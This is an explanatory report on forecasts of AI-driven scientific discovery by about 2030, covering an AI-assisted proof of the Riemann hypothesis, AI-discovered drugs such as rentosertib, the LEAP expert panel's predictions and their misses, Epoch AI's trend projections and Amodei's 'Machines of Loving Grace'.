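# AI-Driven Scientific Discovery by 2030: Which Breakthroughs Are Forecast and Who Would Have Access

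## What the forecasts cover and the terms they use

AI-driven discovery means a new scientific result that people would probably not have reached, or would have reached much later, without artificial intelligence (AI). Forecasters, research institutes and AI companies have published predictions of such discoveries by the early 2030s in mathematics, medicine, materials, energy and weather forecasting. These predictions are hard to compare because a result that counts as finished in one field may be only the start of ten years' work in another.

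On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found the proof together with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A day later, the maintainers of the proof-checking language Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That same week, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* presented proteins designed by the company's general AI models, with laboratory evidence of binding across five targets. Many drugs begin as a molecule that binds to the right target. But if one of these proteins turned out to be a good medicine, it would still need years of safety studies, several rounds of trials in people and a regulator's approval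 before doctors could prescribe it.

### From a question to a benefit

Six steps lie between a scientific question and a person who is better off for the answer:

1. Choose a problem, and decide what would count as solving it.
2. Produce a candidate: a proposed proof, molecule, material or design that nobody has checked yet.
3. Verify the candidate, by computer or in the laboratory, to find out whether it is correct or works.
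4. Test it at scale or in people. A trial in patients is verification too, but it takes so much longer than a laboratory test that it needs its own line.
5. Get it approved, if it is a drug, or built, if it is a power plant or a factory process.
6. Deliver it to the people who need it, in a form they can use and at a price they can pay.

Mathematicians chose the Riemann hypothesis as a problem to solve long ago. The Clay Mathematics Institute lists it among its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offers $1 million for a proof, as Yates explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). The hard part was finding a candidate solution. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to resolve the hypothesis, but had produced a new partial result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the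 problem as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That description was reasonable in August and held for three months.

Verification then took about a day. Alpöge had released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, without an ordinary paper. Volunteers checked that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly this statement, and that the proof passes several separately written checking programs. People must judge whether a formal statement has the right meaning, and according to the Lean community blog, experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted this one. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a repeat of the verification on the University of Waterloo's servers.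 All 175,187 files compiled, and a second checker found no errors in the roughly 1.5 million declarations on which the theorems depend.

A theorem has no side effects and needs no licence, so large-scale testing and approval mostly do not apply. Delivery still matters, because mathematicians want an argument they can follow and reuse. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof. Torres also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects distilling the ideas to take years. That work began at once, and on 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers with the help of AI models. The draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and still rested on thirteen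 hypotheses that it did not prove.

Insilico Medicine developed the drug rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease with a high death rate. According to the 2024 paper *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company's AI software picked an enzyme called TNIK as the target and then generated a molecule to block it. The company took about 18 months to get from discovering the target to choosing a preclinical candidate, the molecule it would take forward towards human trials. This usually takes three to five years, according to the review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, so AI may have saved one and a half to three and a half years.

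After that the drug went through the same stages as any other. Researchers tested it in animals and then, for safety, in 78 healthy volunteers, with a separate safety trial in China. They then ran a phase IIa trial, which is an early test of whether a drug helps patients, in 71 people with the disease. Those on the highest dose gained on average 98.4 millilitres of forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Doctors regard about 80 millilitres as the smallest change that matters to a patient. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and only some of the patients took the highest dose. Larger trials normally follow a result like this before a regulator makes a decision. All the time saved in these figures was saved before human testing began.

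### Assisting, discovering and benefiting

"AI will transform lung medicine by 2030" could mean that AI will help scientists who work on lung disease, that AI will make a discovery about it, or that patients' breathing will improve. These could happen in different years, and one could happen without the others.

*Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes how scientists in 2022 combined experiments with an AI prediction to obtain the structure of Pfs48/45, a protein that the malaria parasite needs to develop inside the mosquito. Leading experimental methods had failed to determine this structure. AI had therefore assisted scientists and, on a generous reading, helped make a discovery. The structure can guide vaccine design, but a vaccine would be a further discovery with its own trials, and protection for people living with malaria would come later still.

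The claims are easy to confuse, even in careful work. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) describes Insilico's drug as having reached phase II with positive results and been "developed in under 18 months". A reader could take this to mean 18 months from idea to tested medicine, but in the drug's own paper, that figure covers only the time up to the preclinical candidate. Channing and Ghosh also cite OpenAI's plans for an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026 and an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. These company targets are dates for what a machine can do, not forecasts that anybody will be healthier or richer.

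People also disagree about where assistance stops and discovery starts. Alpöge guided Claude through months of work on the Riemann hypothesis. According to Torres, Quanta Magazine compared this work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt. Both cases count as AI-driven discovery under the definition given above, which requires only that the result would not have come nearly so soon without AI, not that the AI worked alone.

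Channing and Ghosh use a stricter definition of scientific discovery, which requires new explanatory understanding of natural phenomena and not just accurate prediction. They cite an AI model that predicted the paths of planets very well without having learned Newton's law of gravitation. Their definition concerns nature, so it fits pure mathematics awkwardly, but requiring an explanation there too would give the Riemann result a later date. The hypothesis has had a correct proof since November 2026, but an explanation that mathematicians can teach one another may be years off, so two forecasters could agree on every fact and still put the discovery in different years.

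The long wait between discovery and benefit has exceptions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the company BenevolentAI used AI to identify baricitinib, an existing drug, as a treatment, and Channing and Ghosh report that the US regulator authorised this use within a year. Doctors already knew a good deal about the drug's safety and the emergency sped up the remaining steps, but a newly invented molecule has neither advantage.

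### Models, agents and candidates

Manyika (2026), in *Introductory Notes*, traces the use of AI in science back to the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved 38 theorems from a standard work of logic. For most of the decades since, the useful systems were specialised models, which are AI systems built for one scientific task. The best-known modern example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins but cannot write an email or prove a theorem. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in the laboratory could take months or years, but AlphaFold predicts it from the sequence of amino acids in minutes. Its makers have released predictions for more than 200 million proteins (on terms that differ between versions of the system), and Manyika counts over 3.3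 million scientists in more than 190 countries who have used them.

A general-purpose model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, learns from broad data and can reason, write and code in many fields. It works as an assistant when a scientist asks it to summarise papers or check code. An AI agent is the same kind of model set up to carry out many steps by itself, using tools such as code and search. Jedlička places assistants and agents on one scale of increasing independence, which seems right, since several products now do both jobs. He adds a further category, in which AI also controls laboratory robots. One such system, ChemAgents, carried out and analysed 100 automated experiments in a search for new catalysts made from five metals.

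The tasks done with specialised and general-purpose models have begun to overlap. Researchers used to design proteins with specialised biology models, but OpenAI has now done some protein design with a general-purpose model that uses reasoning and code.

AI systems of any kind can now produce candidates much more easily than researchers can verify them. Google DeepMind's materials model GNoME proposed 2.2 million new crystal structures, and Channing and Ghosh count 736 that outside researchers had made, or about one in 3,000. The untested ones may be good, but nobody knows yet. A forecast that counts candidates as discoveries will always look further ahead of schedule than one that counts only candidates that have passed testing. Manyika, who oversees research at Google and has good reason to be optimistic, acknowledges that some simulated breakthroughs in the field did not match reality.

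By December 2026 the strongest general-purpose models could help prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, such as the Riemann hypothesis, and could solve many lesser problems from one prompt. Another case was the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI released a solution in September, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports a stronger one from Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster in November. In biology the models could design proteins that bind to a target in a laboratory test, an early stage of making a drug.

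### How to read a forecast

Most published forecasts of discovery give a year or a probability, and the figure is often a median, the middle answer in a group. Suppose five forecasters predict when a regulator will first approve a drug designed by AI, and their answers are 2028, 2029, 2031, 2034 and 2060. The median is 2031, but the average is a little over 2036 because of the one very late answer. If that answer were 2090, the median would still be 2031. Survey organisers like medians for this stability, but a reader told only that "experts predict 2031" would not learn that two of the five expect the approval before 2030.

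A conditional forecast is a forecast of what will happen if a certain condition is met. One member of the group might see a 60% chance of approval by 2030 if AI progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it is not. If she also thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, her overall forecast is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20%, or 32%. Quoting the 60% without its condition would nearly double her overall forecast. If progress is not rapid, nobody can score the 60% forecast, because its condition was not met.

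A forecast also needs a rule for deciding whether it came true. Baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug that AI helped identify as a COVID-19 treatment, would count as "AI finds a treatment" but not as "AI designs a new drug". The forecast dates for those two wordings are likely to differ by several years.

A median forecast is the date by which forecasters think an event is about as likely as not to have happened, so it doesn't show how much chance they give to a much earlier date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about advanced AI, as saying that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier". If 2035 was a median, those forecasters may well have left some chance of a proof in 2026. How wrong they were depends on the size of that chance, which the quote doesn't include. Still,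 a forecast that was nine years off only a week beforehand is hard to explain by bad luck alone.

This report covers which discoveries are plausible by about 2030 and how far they will have moved from candidate to delivery. It also covers who will have access to the AI systems that produce the candidates and to the medicines, materials and knowledge that result.

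## What expert panels predict, and how their predictions have fared

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same experts roughly every month about the progress, use and effects of AI. The second survey, in August and September 2025, recorded what these experts expected from AI in science a year before it began to settle famous problems in mathematics. They expected much slower progress in mathematics than actually occurred. It is harder to tell whether they also underestimated progress in medicine, because most of those forecasts can't be checked yet.

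### How the panel works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveys 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry staff, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute sought experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as much-cited AI researchers and staff of leading AI companies. It also recruited about 1,400 members of the US public and 60 superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on world events. The panel has no group of biologists, chemists or doctors, so its forecasts about drugs come mostly from people who know AI better than they know medicine.

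People who agree to answer monthly surveys about AI may not think like those who decline. Of the experts who answered the first survey, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. This movement tries to do the most good with limited resources and has a strong interest in AI risk. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. The institute corrects for this by giving less weight to over-represented groups and counting the four fields equally, which hardly changed the results.

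Each question asks for a probability, a single number or a range. For a range, each person gives three figures, which they think the true value has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Every question comes with background data and a written rule for settling it. The institute prefers to settle questions with outside data, such as company reports or the US regulator's list of new drugs. If there are none, it plans to ask the panel for its best estimate on the day the question is settled.

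The institute pays prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules under which people do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. It scores probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 if the event happens and 0.2² = 0.04 if it doesn't. For ranges, the penalty per unit of error on the 25th-percentile estimate is three times as large when the estimate is too high as when it is too low, and the reverse is true for the 75th-percentile estimate.

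The headline number for a group is usually the median of its members' middle forecasts, which leaves out how much the members disagree and how uncertain each one is. When Murphy and colleagues combined the full ranges of all the experts, they found that 51% of the variation came from disagreement between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty. They found no systematic difference between the four fields, so economists were not systematically more sceptical than people from AI companies.

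### What the panel expected of science

The science survey had responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute counts 97 of the experts as policy researchers, the largest expert group. The table gives the experts' median forecasts and, in brackets, the range covering the middle half of their forecasts where Murphy and colleagues report it.

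| Question | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% (3–20%) | 20% (10–50%) | 60% (30–81%) |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs | 1.6% | 5% | 25% (10–50%) |
| Share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine that engage with AI | not asked | about 30% | not asked |

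Optimists about the Millennium problems most often cited a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Many also pointed to AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and argued that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof.

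The sceptics answered that a gifted teenager can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Several sceptics thought language models could recombine old ideas but would never produce the new concepts these problems needed. One of them, a mathematician, wrote that AI could use known techniques to get new results, but only ones the best mathematicians would find very easy. One expert put the chance that anyone could solve any of the problems at no more than 60%.

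The drug question measures sales only of drugs that the US regulator approved in the year being forecast or the year before, so one very successful product could change the result a lot. A drug counts as AI-discovered only if its development depended on AI capabilities that appeared after 2022. Optimists cited faster cycles of designing and testing molecules, and the high success rate of AI-discovered drugs in the first phase of human trials. Sceptics replied that this advantage had disappeared by the second phase, and that a drug usually takes more than ten years to get through trials and approval.

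This was the one subject on which superforecasters expected more from AI than the experts did. Their median forecast for 2040 was 45%, compared with 25% for the experts and 15% for the public. On most other questions, they agreed with the experts or expected less. For example, their median forecast was that driverless cars would provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the experts' median was 20%.

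The third forecast is a tenfold rise in the share of papers that engage with AI. A paper counts if its abstract contains at least one term from a list of AI keywords, so a paper that criticises AI counts as much as one that AI made possible. The share was about 3% in 2022, having roughly tripled in four years, and optimists noted that this growth came before ChatGPT. Sceptics pointed to errors that are hard to trace, researchers' resistance to change and the many medical papers for which ordinary statistics work better. A tenfold rise would show that AI assists science widely, but it would be weak evidence of how much AI discovers.

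### Slow, moderate or rapid progress

The institute's first survey, in the summer of 2025, described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can review the literature on almost any topic as well as a good PhD student, but "genuine scientific breakthroughs remain almost entirely the result of human-run labs". In the moderate scenario, research teams use automated laboratories to make rapid but not revolutionary advances in solar cells or parts for fusion reactors. In the rapid scenario, AI researchers compress years of work into days, weeks or months and produce, for example, cures tailored to one patient's cancer. All three scenarios describe what AI can do at a reasonable cost, whether or not regulators or employers allow it.

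The LEAP survey asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. Murphy and colleagues first reported these predicted vote shares as the chances that each scenario would happen. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, compared the question with an election forecast. A prediction that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that she has a 55% chance of winning.

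*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, shows how an expert's best answer can differ from the probability she gives to rapid progress. In its example, she thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to do so by mistake if it isn't. The average vote share she should expect is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. This is her best answer because the institute squares the errors when it scores forecasts. If it added up the absolute errors instead, her best answer would be 20%, the most likely share.

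Probably few respondents did this calculation in the middle of a long survey. The question and its scenarios fill about three pages, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some of the answers are probably plain probabilities, but nobody can say which.

After an exchange with titotal, the institute corrected the text, which now reads that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. It made the same correction to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The institute still defends the question because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but it can count votes and so reward accuracy. That is a fair reason to include such a question, though titotal seems right that the institute should also have asked for the probability of the rapid scenario.

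Bouchard's first complaint was that even the slow scenario includes substantial progress, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that no option describes a standstill. People may therefore have started from too high a baseline. A LEAP author replied that "best match" also covers worlds slower than the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that scenario.

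Another weakness has emerged since then. AI has produced several breakthroughs in mathematics, so the slow scenario's sentence about breakthroughs no longer fits that field, though it may still fit other sciences in 2030. A panelist who votes that year will have to decide how to weigh AI's progress in mathematics against its progress in household chores.

### What has happened since

Two solutions to Millennium problems appeared in the autumn of 2026, a year after the science survey. On 8 September OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents working under its mathematicians had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, as Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The median expert had given such an event a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027, and in the everyday sense it happened more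 than a year before then.

LEAP's written rule is stricter. The question resolves as "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution or substantially helped people find one. If people found it with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that it probably could not have come about without AI.

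The mathematicians' test should be easy to pass. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged in its paper the joint work of mathematicians and AI models, and few people would call the AI's share trivial.

The difficulty is timing, because under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute will consider a proposed solution only after it has appeared in a qualifying publication, two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world have generally accepted it. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who co-authored the LEAP paper, goes through these conditions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Even if the two-year wait for Navier–Stokes began on the day of the announcement, it would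 end in September 2028. For the Riemann hypothesis, the wait may not have begun yet, because Alpöge released computer code without an ordinary paper.

The 2027 question will therefore probably settle as "no", unless the Clay institute publicly says before then that one of the problems is solved. LEAP's rule doesn't require the institute to award a prize, so OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize, which The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, need not affect the result. A "yes" for 2030 is likely but not certain. In the one earlier case, the Poincaré conjecture, seven years passed between publication and the award, and a wait that long would put the Navier–Stokes award in 2033.

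The median forecast of 10% for the 2027 question gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01 if the question settles as "no". If it settles as "yes", the score is 0.81, much worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by answering 50%. Mayland had found the two-year rule and put 2027 at 2%, a forecast about the Clay institute's procedures that had little to do with mathematics. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, mainly because he took the statement from Google DeepMind seriously.

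The question's detailed terms don't fully explain the panel's caution, though. A two-year wait hardly matters for a 2040 deadline, yet the median expert still saw a 40% chance of failure by then, and a quarter of the experts put the chance of success at about 30% or less. Those forecasts were about what AI and mathematicians could do, and they now look badly wrong. One event can't refute a 30% forecast, but the reasons behind it can be checked individually. Events in 2026 disproved the belief that the models of the time could never lead to work of this kind.

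Forecasts are easier to compare with results on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days, run by the research group Epoch AI. At the time of the first LEAP survey, the best AI score was 19%. The median expert predicted 75% by the end of 2030, and the public's median was 50%. Only 23% of the experts gave a middle forecast of 90% or more. Models had reached 94% by September 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

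LEAP's question covers only the first three tiers of difficulty, not Tier 4, whose problems can take experts weeks or months. If the 94% is for the first three tiers, it exceeded the 2030 forecast by 19 points, more than four years early. If it includes Tier 4, the experts underestimated progress by even more, since those problems are much harder. The institute could still adjust the result if it found that models had seen the problems in training.

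Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found the same pattern well beyond mathematics. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2026 was 32%, and he had been more optimistic than most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

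An earlier tournament run by the institute had a similar result. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, it asked about 80 superforecasters and a small group of AI experts to predict future scores on several AI tests, including MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Murphy and colleagues report that by 2025 it was clear both groups had significantly underestimated progress, though the experts had been more optimistic. Forecasters with a good record on elections and wars seem to do less well on AI benchmarks. One likely reason is that superforecasters rely on how often things happened in the past, which usually works but is a poor guide when progress keeps speeding up.

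### How the panel had moved by spring 2026

The eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated a question from the first about how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. On its scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Answers changed little despite nine months of rapid progress in AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average for experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's hardly changed.

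The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

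The 2050 forecast is thus conditional, and removing the condition makes the date later. Someone who held exactly these median views would see a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance (0.8 × 50%) by 2050, and would reach even odds only in the later 2050s.

A date like this is compatible with AI proving great theorems in 2026, because the definition requires all occupations and mathematics is only one. Still, the panel gave these answers four months before the Navier–Stokes announcement, and one of its shorter-term forecasts already looked too low before the survey closed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, in hours of expert work. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened,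 METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, which was about 84% of the increase the experts expected by December.

### AI as a forecaster of science

If people are too slow to see advances coming, AI models might do better, since they can read far more of the literature. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. Their test, CUSP, has 17,429 questions based on 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight disciplines. They asked six models about advances that came after the models' training data ended. The questions took four forms: whether an advance would happen, which method would achieve it, how the model itself would go about it, and in which month the result would appear.

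The models were good at picking the method from a list of four. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, was right 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The models did worse at predicting whether an advance would happen. None scored above 53%, and GPT-5.4 scored 49%, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. When the models had to propose a method without a list, their plans were plausible but had little in common with what scientists went on to do. GPT-5.4 scored 3.3 out of 10 for how well its plans matched the real ones.

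One of the events was a study in mice of a new type of opioid that strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without worsening their side effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 predicted that no method would show this by December 2025, on the grounds that the claim was new and narrow. When asked for a date, it predicted November 2029, but the result came out in December 2025.

All six models' predicted dates were too late on average, by 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and by almost three years for the older GPT-4o. Some of this error comes from the test's design. Every event in the test had happened by March 2026, and GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so its predictions for events after that date could be years too late but only months too early. The test was also drawn from published results, so it left out advances that people expected but that never came, which would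 have revealed predictions that were too early. The poor yes-or-no scores are stronger evidence against the models. Giving the models search access to material from before the cutoff helped, but only partly.

GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may do better. CUSP's questions are also about single findings, while LEAP's are about broad trends, so CUSP can't show whether a model would have beaten the LEAP panel on the Millennium question. On this evidence, AI forecasts predict scientific advances too late, as human forecasts do, so for now there is no good reason to replace human forecasts with AI ones.

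### Do the misses carry over to medicine?

The misses show that the panel underestimated how good AI would become at reasoning, which is useful in finding drugs. Todd's revenue figures suggest that the error isn't limited to tasks that a computer can check. If experts were years too late on FrontierMath, 5% may also be far too low for AI-discovered drugs in 2030, though the misses don't necessarily justify raising every forecast.

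But better reasoning shortens only part of drug development. LEAP gave its forecasters average times for drugs that got through trials between 2011 and 2020: 2.3 years for phase I, 3.6 for phase II, 3.3 for phase III and 1.3 for approval, or 10.5 years in all. At that pace, a molecule that enters its first human trial in January 2027 would reach the market in mid-2037. Even at twice that pace, it would not reach the market until 2032.

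The 2030 question leaves even less time, because it counts drugs approved in 2029 or 2030. At the average pace, a drug approved on the last day of 2030 would have begun phase III around the end of May 2026, before either of the Millennium results. Almost none of the molecules invented by the models of late 2026 can affect the answer, however good those models are, though emergency approval could speed up a few. A new use for an old drug, as with baricitinib, wouldn't help, because the institute works from the regulator's list of novel drugs. The 5% forecast may turn out wrong, but the reasons would lie in trials that were already under way, and the surprising results in mathematics are very weak evidence about those trials.

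The case for 2040 is better. A molecule that enters trials before about mid-2030 could win approval by 2040 at the average pace, so molecules developed with several more years of stronger models would count. The experts' 25% is probably too low, and the superforecasters' 45% seems more sensible. Rapid AI progress could bring large gains to health. The panel forecast some of them in a later survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

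A higher share of sales for AI-discovered drugs would not by itself be a medical benefit. Once nearly every company uses modern AI to find molecules, most new drugs will count as AI-discovered, even if no more drugs reach patients and they work no better than before. To forecast a medical benefit, the panel would have to predict how many more drugs will succeed in trials, and a theorem provides no evidence about trial success.

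## Trend extrapolations, scenarios and company leaders' predictions

Some forecasters extend a measured trend, reason from what a very capable AI could do, or describe several possible futures in detail. Members of a panel can reach their numbers in any way they like, but these forecasters commit to a method, so readers can check their reasoning step by step. By December 2026, events had already tested some of the steps.

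### Extending the trends

In September 2025, while LEAP's experts were answering their science survey, the research group Epoch AI published *AI in 2030*, a forecast based mainly on trends. Google DeepMind commissioned the report, though Epoch AI says the conclusions are its own. The report projects test scores from computing power, and useful work from test scores.

The computing power used to train the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI expected the largest models of 2030 to use about 1,000 times as much as those of 2025 (fourfold growth for five years gives 4⁵, or 1,024). One training run would then take about 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. The largest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years for that, according to Epoch AI's summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?* The machines would cost over $100 billion and draw gigawatts of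 electricity. Epoch AI examined whether a shortage of money, chips, data or power would stop the trend before 2030, and found none that clearly would.

More computing power usually brings better scores. On GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, it accounts for a little under half of the variation between models. Better training methods and other factors also matter, but the trend is clear enough to extend once scores have started to rise. While models are still guessing, nobody can tell how much more computing power they need to improve. According to Epoch AI, for example, larger models had not yet made much progress on proving a substantial new theorem without human help.

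In mathematics, Epoch AI expected models to solve FrontierMath, the set of expert-level problems that LEAP also asked about, as early as 2027. It expected that by 2030 AI would help mathematicians sketch arguments, find relevant results and turn proofs into machine-checked code. It also called it plausible that AI would prove substantial theorems by itself before 2030.

In molecular biology, Epoch AI expected AI to solve the standard tests of predicting how a small molecule attaches to a protein within a few years. It thought predicting which proteins attach to each other would take longer, because current systems report many false matches. It also expected AI to answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures by 2030, though it was very unsure of that date. It expected few if any of the drugs approved by 2030 to have benefited from the AI tools of 2025.

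AI weather models already beat traditional methods at ranges from hours to weeks. Epoch AI expected further gains to come mainly from better forecasts of rare events and from new data, such as live readings from more sensors. Its main findings on weather include no target score, so its prediction will be hard to check in 2030.

AI scored 94% on FrontierMath in September 2026, ahead of the forecasts. The trend line was a little too slow, but much closer than LEAP's median forecast. AI has also proved substantial theorems, with varying amounts of human guidance. These results are consistent with Epoch AI's forecasts, which it had described as a minimum. But its method could not put a date on the most important development in mathematics in 2026, because there was no rising score to extrapolate.

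The forecast about medicines still looks sound, given how long trials take.

### What a 10–20% gain would mean

Epoch AI also estimated that AI assistants would raise scientists' productivity by 10–20% within tasks that don't involve experiments. The figure comes from randomised trials with software engineers who used Copilot, a coding assistant, from late 2023. The full text presents it as a minimum, while the summary more modestly presents it as the gain that AI would "eventually lead to". The summary also cites a review of seven studies of software engineers. Six found gains of 20–70%, and the seventh, which may have had the most careful method, found that AI slowed the engineers down by 20%.

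When AI speeds up only some of a project's tasks, the whole project speeds up by less. Suppose a ten-month biology project consists of five months of desk work and five months of waiting for cells to grow. If AI helps a scientist get 20% more done per hour at her desk, the desk work takes about 4.2 months and the project about 9.2. Even if AI did all the desk work instantly, the project would still take five months.

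The 10–20% figure now looks much too low for mathematics, which is nearly all desk work, because a coding assistant from 2023 is a poor guide to systems that can prove theorems. For laboratory sciences, the share of time spent on experiments matters more than the exact percentage.

### Amodei's compressed century

Extending a trend provides little information about an AI far more capable than any that exists. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei assumes such an AI exists and considers how much faster science could then progress. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells AI models. He acknowledges that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise the technology, and he describes his predictions as guesses about a world in which everything goes right.

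Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks, and can direct experiments through people or laboratory robots. Millions of copies would run at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

He accepts that factors other than intelligence also limit science. Cells grow at their own speed, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and the law requires trials. But he argues that progress in biology depends heavily on a few discoveries. He guesses that biologists make about one a year and that these discoveries account for more than half of the field's progress. His examples include the gene-editing tool CRISPR, cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells.

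Amodei thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once. Ten times the usual rate would give 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

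His list of what this could bring includes:

- prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases
- a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths
- prevention of Alzheimer's disease and most genetic diseases
- cures for most mental illness
- a human lifespan of about 150 years

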